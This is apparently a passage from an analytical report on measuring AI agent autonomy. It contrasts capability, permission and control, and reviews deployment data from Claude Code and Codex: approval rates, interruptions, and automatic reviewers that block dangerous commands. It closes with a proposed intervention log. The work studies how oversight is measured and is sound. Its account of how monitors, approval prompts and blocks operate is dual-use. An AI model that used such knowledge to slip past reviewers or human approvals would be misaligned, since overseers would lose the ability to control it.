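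Only orchestration and human involvement directly concern who decides. Actions and environment concern what an agent could affect, and observability matters to Barber and Martin's measure only if the people watching intervene. An application can score high on one of the two relevant attributes and low on the other. Composio never consults a user, but its developers fixed in advance how its agents interact. GPT-Academic always consults a user but sets no limit on how its agents interact. If the three scores counted as 1, 2 and 3 points, both applications would get 4 points out of 6 on these two attributes.

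The setting for human input can also mislead. An agent set to "always" ask for input after each step may still carry on without a person deciding anything, if its developer has given it an automatic reply that takes effect after a delay. An application may also contain several agents that never talk to the user and one that does. The inspection would rate the several as highly autonomous on human involvement, even if they take every order from the one that does, which would put them in the same position as Copy B.

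### Strong and weak agents under tight and loose approval

Suppose two agents each make 10,000 purchases a year for a company. The strong agent chooses wrongly 2 percent of the time and the weak agent 20 percent. Under tight approval, a manager reviews every purchase. Under loose approval, the manager reviews only the most expensive 5 percent, where mistakes are as common as in the rest. The manager blocks 90 percent of the wrong purchases they review and none of the right ones.

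| | Purchases the agent may make without approval | Purchases the manager blocks | Wrong purchases that go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent, tight approval | 0 | 180 | 20 |
| Weak agent, tight approval | 0 | 1,800 | 200 |
| Strong agent, loose approval | 9,500 | 9 | 191 |
| Weak agent, loose approval | 9,500 | 90 | 1,910 |

The number of purchases an agent may make without approval depends only on the rules, so it is the same for both agents under the same rules. The number of wrong purchases also depends on the agent. The weak agent under tight approval lets through 200 wrong purchases and the strong agent under loose approval lets through 191, so a company that judged autonomy from these results would treat the two as equals, although the weak agent may buy nothing without approval and the strong agent may buy nearly everything.

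The blocked purchases are more informative about control. The manager interferes twice as often with the strong agent under tight approval as with the weak agent under loose approval. The weak agent therefore has more control over what it buys, though giving it that control may be unwise. The manager would probably check 10,000 purchases less carefully than 500. If they caught only half of the mistakes under tight approval, 100 wrong purchases would get through with the strong agent and 1,000 with the weak agent.

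### Where capability and control meet

The same table gives a reason not to separate capability from control completely. Under tight approval the two agents have identical permissions, but the manager overrules the weak agent ten times as often. A weak agent needs more intervention, and each intervention takes a decision away from it. If a programmer takes over whenever an agent gets stuck, a less capable agent will have less control, whatever level its designers intended.

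Capability therefore affects control, but only because of how other agents respond. If nobody rescued the weak agent, it would keep making bad decisions with complete control over them. Barber and Martin's definition gives the right answer in both cases because it counts a rescue as a loss of control but doesn't count a mistake as one.

Capable agents also tend to get more permission. Zheng and colleagues build this into their method, and Safin and Balta (2026) give a reason for it in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. The less people take part in an agent's work, the fewer chances they have to correct its errors, so an agent that works alone must either be reliable or have little power to do harm. In one of their examples, a system that scans new legislation all day and posts summaries for staff needs little supervision because it can't change official records. An agent that files contracts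 by itself, changing official records at each step, is much harder to justify.

The legislation scanner example weakens the link between capability and permission, because an organisation can give a less capable agent a lot of freedom by restricting what it can reach. Still, organisations that follow this reasoning will give their most capable agents the most freedom when the stakes are the same. Capability and permission will then rise together across the agents in use, and anyone surveying those agents could easily mistake one for the other. An experimenter can avoid this by running the same agent under several sets of permissions.

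The most serious objection is that an agent needs some capability to have any control at all. Suppose a company gives a simple download program the goal of collecting all the missing reports and full permission to decide how. If the program can only fetch a file from an address that someone supplies, it can't form a plan, so it makes no decisions even though nobody interferes with it. Barber and Martin's requirement that an agent actively use its capabilities to pursue its goal excludes this program from the scale, just as it excludes an idle one.

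Most agents fall between this program and one that can plan anything. Suppose an agent may use any of 64 servers but can find only 2 of them. By the earlier logarithmic measure, its permission covers log₂ 64 = 6 bits of choice, but it can exercise only 1. A more capable agent that can find all 64 but may use only 4 has 2 bits, so it has more control over the choice despite its narrower permission. Capability and permission limit control separately, and an analyst needs to know both to calculate it.

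### Official definitions

Official definitions were not written to make these distinctions. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Recital 12 explains autonomy with a phrase that combines independence from people with the capability to work without them. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set a very low threshold for autonomy, excluding only systems that work entirely under manual human control.

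The OECD's definition, which the European one closely follows, treats autonomy as varying between AI systems. Its 2024 explanatory memorandum describes autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement, once people have delegated autonomy to it and automated the process. Delegation involves permission, which the European recital leaves out, while "can learn or act" is mainly about capability. Both definitions refer only to human involvement, so they would treat Copy A and Copy B alike. Neither provides a scale for measuring the degree of autonomy.

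An older definition adds task scope. In 2005 guidance that Cihon and colleagues quote, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology called a system fully autonomous if people expected it to accomplish its mission, "within a defined scope, without human intervention". Lower levels depended partly on the complexity of the mission and the difficulty of the environment.

AI companies' definitions of an agent differ similarly. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, which requires language models to direct their own processes and tools, "maintaining control over how they accomplish tasks". OpenAI's definition does not specify whom the agent must be independent of, so Copy B might satisfy it by finishing the job without human help. Anthropic's is much closer to Barber and Martin's, and Copy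 B would not satisfy it because another program directs every step it takes.

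## Records of intervention in deployed agents

Ratings describe what an agent can or may do, but not what happens once people start using it. Companies that run agents keep records of each session, and these records show how often someone stepped in. One of the largest studies of such records, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), covers millions of interactions. It informally defines autonomy as how far an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight, so it applies the human test that Barber and Martin rejected.

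### Anthropic's two sources

One source was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where the company could follow each session from start to finish. The other was Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. Thousands of customers use the API, but Anthropic cannot reliably link their requests into sessions, so it studied 998,481 tool calls individually. Each tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message.

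Claude rated the autonomy of each tool call from 1 to 10, with low scores for following explicit human instructions and high scores for operating independently. Routine checks that a computer system was still running averaged 8.0, among the highest. A program that makes such checks may have almost nothing to decide, so its high score probably reflects the lack of human involvement more than any control over decisions.

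People took some part in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. These figures could be too high, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, or too low, because it couldn't detect whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data themselves. The study covers only one company's models, in late 2025 and early 2026.

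### Long turns

In Claude Code, a turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout the study. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose over about three months from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes by early January 2026. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled.

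Independent data show a similar pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes.

A 45-minute turn shows that nobody interrupted Claude for 45 minutes, but not how much Claude decided in that time. It might have spent 40 minutes waiting for tests to run, or worked through a list in which the user had specified every step. A 45-second turn could include the choice of a whole design. Turn length also depends on how fast the model writes. Anthropic sells a version of one model that produces text 2.5 times as quickly. If writing text took up all of a 45-minute turn, that version would make the same decisions in 18 minutes.

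Anthropic points out that the longest turns grew steadily, without jumping when it released new models. It infers that capability alone did not cause the growth, and that users were also coming to trust Claude and giving it more ambitious tasks. This is plausible, although the growth would also look smooth if users switched to each new model gradually.

### Approvals and interruptions

At the time of the study, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, which could explain some of the difference.

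Automatic approval changes an agent's permissions, because the user gives up the right to block each action. It changes control much less if the user wasn't reading the requests anyway. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests. Most of these requests were probably safe, so the percentage alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

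An experiment in the same report is stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Even so, a record of 50 approvals is poor evidence that a person took part in each decision.

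Users took plans much more seriously than commands, rejecting 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval. A log that counts approved commands and plans together would therefore mostly reflect the commands, where people have the least influence.

Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5 percent of turns for new users to about 9 percent for experienced ones. Experienced users thus seem to control Claude less by one measure and more by the other. Anthropic's explanation, which fits both trends, is that they stop approving every step and instead watch for problems.

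The rate does not measure how much each interruption changed, so "Use the other folder" counts the same as "Start again with a different design." Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of cases, a category that includes both information and orders. In another 17 percent, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, in 7 percent because they had already got enough help, and in only 5 percent because their requirements had changed.

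Counts of interruptions also exclude anything the user says after a turn ends. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns but pushed back in about 46 percent, by correcting Claude, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Counting pushback as intervention makes the rate about ten times as high. A failure report may only give Claude information, though, so Barber and Martin's measure would not count all pushback.

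### When the agent asks

An agent can also hand a decision to its user. Anthropic found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35 percent of its stops, Claude offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it asked for approval before acting. In these cases the user made or shared the decision. In another 12 percent, Claude requested passwords or other access, which the user could supply without deciding anything about the work.

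Baumann and colleagues found the opposite balance, with Claude asking for clarification in about 3 percent of turns and users interrupting in 3.5 to 5.2 percent, depending on how much of the code Claude wrote. The results may differ because the developers who share their logs are unusual, or because the two studies classified stops differently. It is therefore unclear whether the agent or its user more often starts the conversation about what to do next.

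Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude made more decisions without intervention, but probably in part because it needed less help, so the figures don't distinguish an increase in its capability from people's greater willingness to let it work alone.

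### Comparison with task length

Anthropic compared its longest turns, which lasted about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, with METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledged that the two measures are not directly comparable but took the gap to suggest a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

The comparison only weakly supports that conclusion. The horizon is measured in human working time, so an agent might finish a five-hour task in a ten-minute turn. The model also fails half the time on tasks of that length, so a user who checks its work every few minutes may be giving it as much freedom as it can handle.

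OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) uses a more suitable unit, the time a request would take a person. A language model estimated this time for requests to Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. By May 2026, 70.2 percent of sampled individual users had made at least one request estimated at over an hour, and 25.6 percent had made at least one estimated at over eight hours, a full day's work. These figures count users rather than requests, and they don't show whether the agent succeeded.

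Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured how long Codex ran for each person. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee ran it for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of work in an average day, the equivalent of three agents around the clock. In one week, nearly 28.6 percent of OpenAI users had five or more agents running at once at some point. Nobody can follow five agents as closely as one, so these users probably left many decisions to Codex. Running time measures only how much work people delegate, so it can't be used to identify those decisions.

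### Who makes which decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes much closer to measuring control over decisions. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or the user. It also sorted them into planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and execution (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

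On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. In Barber and Martin's terms, Claude had limited autonomy over the project as a whole and a lot of autonomy over its parts. Copy B was in a similar position when another program chose the report and let Copy B choose the server.

The two percentages are more useful than a single total, because the total again depends on how finely the analyst divides the work. In a session with 10 decisions of each kind, a typical user makes 9 of 20, or 45 percent. If the analyst divides the same execution work into 40 decisions instead of 10, the user makes 15 of 50, or 30 percent.

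The study also allows a comparison with a simpler measure of autonomy, the number of actions an agent takes per turn. Claude took about 8 actions per turn when users made over 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80 percent of the planning decisions. Claude therefore tends to take more actions per turn when it has more control, but a large shift in who decides only doubles the number.

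Experienced users interrupt Claude more often per turn than new users do, but they may interrupt it less often per action. Claude took about 5 actions per prompt for users with little knowledge of the task and 12 for experts. If new and experienced users differed by as much, the new users' 5 interruptions per 100 turns would be 1 per 100 actions, and the experienced users' 9 per 100 turns would be 0.75.

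A language model made the attributions, so their accuracy depends on that model. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model in the majority of sessions, which is a weak standard. The study also leaves out sessions that run without a user present. Finally, it attributes every decision to either Claude or the user, even though Claude can delegate tasks to subagents, which are separate agents that it starts. The study counts decisions by the main agent and by subagents as Claude's, so it cannot show how they divided the decisions. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude delegated at least one task to a subagent in 48 percent of Claude Code sessions.

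### When software gives the approvals

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this mode, in which a program reviews actions in place of the user. Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without review. For riskier actions, such as running most commands, a fast filter checks whether anything looks dangerous, and a slower review examines whatever the filter flags. If the review blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

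The reviewer is an overseer in the same sense as a person with a veto. In the experiment with paid testers, it refused 89 percent of the dangerous commands, while the testers refused 13.6 percent. An agent in auto mode may therefore face more interference than one whose user clicks "approve" without reading, even though a count of human interventions would make it look freer.

The same count treats auto mode like the older setting that approved every action without review. No person approves individual actions in either setting, but in auto mode another system can stop them.

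OpenAI has made a similar change to Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within preset limits and needed no approval. Under the old system, the other 720 would each have stopped to wait for a person. A reviewing agent instead approved 713 and refused 7. After 4 of the refusals Codex found another way to continue, and after the other 3 it asked the user. Stops for a person fell from 720 to 3, but the reviewing agent could still block any of the 720 actions.

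The raw records already contain some of the missing information. Anthropic's telemetry for Claude Code shows whether a permission decision came from the user, the settings or a hook, which is a program that runs automatically at a set point. According to Anthropic's reference for hooks, Claude Code also produces a separate event whenever auto mode denies an action. Analysts could count these denials, but the common measures leave them out. For example, Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* defines a turn as a stretch of activity "bounded by human input", so a turn can look uninterrupted even if software blocked several actions during it.

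### An orchestrator and three subagents

The choice of whose interventions to count matters most when agents work in a team. Suppose a user asks an orchestrator, an agent that directs others, to build an archive of a researcher's reports. It starts one subagent to find the reports, one to download them and one to file them. Each of the four agents faces 25 decisions in pursuing its own goal, and each intervention settles one of them.

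| Agent | User's interventions | Automatic reviewer's interventions | Orchestrator's interventions | Decisions without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 2 | 1 | – | 22 |
| Finder | 0 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| Downloader | 0 | 4 | 2 | 19 |
| Filer | 0 | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Total | 2 | 5 | 18 | 75 |

If only human interventions count, the agents made 98 of the 100 decisions freely. Including the automatic reviewer's interventions reduces the number to 93, and including the orchestrator's reduces it to 75. The filer's score changes most, falling from 100 percent when only human interventions count to 40 percent when every agent's interventions count, because the orchestrator settled 15 of its 25 decisions.

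Suppose the user had reviewed the actions personally and blocked the same five. The number of human interventions would have been 7. Switching to auto mode would cut it to 2, and a chart of this number would appear to show a large gain in autonomy, although the agents would have made the same number of decisions freely.

Orders passed from one agent to another complicate the count further. If the user tells the orchestrator to ignore drafts and it passes this on to all three subagents, three of the orchestrator's 18 interventions came from the user. Crediting them to the user raises the human count from 2 to 5 without changing the total. According to Anthropic, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message inside a subagent, so someone counting user messages in the filer's transcript could easily mistake the orchestrator's orders for human ones.

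The table leaves out the orchestrator's original assignments because giving an agent a goal does not reduce its autonomy in pursuing that goal. For the shared goal of building the archive, however, the subagents had almost no autonomy, because the orchestrator alone decided how to divide the work.

An analyst could also treat the whole team as one agent. The orchestrator's orders would then be internal, leaving 7 interventions from outside. This would help a user who wants to know how often the team needs attention, but not someone trying to find out why the filer put a report in the wrong place.

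### What a log should record

A better log would describe each intervention as well as count it. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that systems should make clear when an intervention starts and ends, and should document its effects and preferably the reasons for it.

Herrmann also distinguishes between interventions in sensing, deciding and acting. Suppose a self-parking car is about to roll over the roots of a tree. The driver can stand in front of the tree so that the car detects an obstacle, tell the car to turn earlier, or make the turn for it. Standing in front of the tree can be just as effective as the other interventions, but it changes only the car's surroundings, so Barber and Martin would not count it as affecting the car's autonomy. Telling the car when to turn intervenes in its decision. Recording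 the stage of each intervention would therefore help an analyst separate those that affect autonomy from the rest.

Herrmann's taxonomy has six levels, in order of the mental effort they demand:

1. Pause the system or reject a decision for the time being.
2. Take over temporarily or change a single decision.
3. Change data or rules for the current situation.
4. Change them to see what happens.
5. Change them for a future period or for certain future cases.
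6. Intervene in several connected processes, allowing for side effects.

Recording the level of each intervention distinguishes an instruction about one decision from a rule that will settle many, which a simple count would treat as equal. In Herrmann's warehouse examples, a person might delay one order until a storm passes (level 1) or delay certain types of order until a supplier updates its warranties (level 5). The levels do not measure how much autonomy an agent has lost, however, because rejecting a plan takes little effort but can undo an hour of the agent's decisions.

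The taxonomy needs two changes to measure autonomy in a group of agents. It covers only interventions by people, and it should also cover programs, which can make most of the same interventions. For example, an automatic reviewer that blocks a command intervenes at level 1. Herrmann also excludes permanent changes as reconfiguration, but a log should include them, because an order that never expires takes more decisions away from an agent than one that lasts an hour.

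The table shows how an entry might look for one of the orchestrator's orders to the filer.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who intervened | The person or program, and the source of any order it passed on | The orchestrator, passing on an order from the user |
| Goal | The goal or subgoal that the decision served | File the reports from 2019 |
| Stage and duration | Sensing, deciding or acting, and when the intervention began and ended | Deciding, from 14:05 until the filing was finished |
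| What changed | The agent's choice before and after | Folders by topic instead of by year |
| Reason | Why the intervention was necessary | The user searches by topic |

Agents already produce some of this information. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) examined an earlier release of the SWE-chat data and found that agents used structured task lists in 1,211 of 5,851 sessions. In those sessions, software could link many interventions to a particular subgoal. In the rest, someone would have to infer the goal from the conversation.

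*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of programming agents, records each block of an agent's work in one row, along with whether the person then continued, corrected it, objected, asked a question, reversed the work or repeated the request. The same format could record how an orchestrator responds to its subagents.

The log must include the agent's choice after an intervention because some interventions fail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of failures between people and agents, describes cases in which a person tries to stop an agent but the attempt doesn't reach it or change what it does. If the log recorded only the attempt, these cases would be wrongly counted as losses of autonomy.

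A log of interventions should also include the decisions in which nobody intervened, because five interventions in 10 decisions is a much higher rate than five in 1,000. It should record approvals separately, since an overseer who approves everything still has the power to refuse. But no such log can show what an agent has stopped proposing because it expects a veto.
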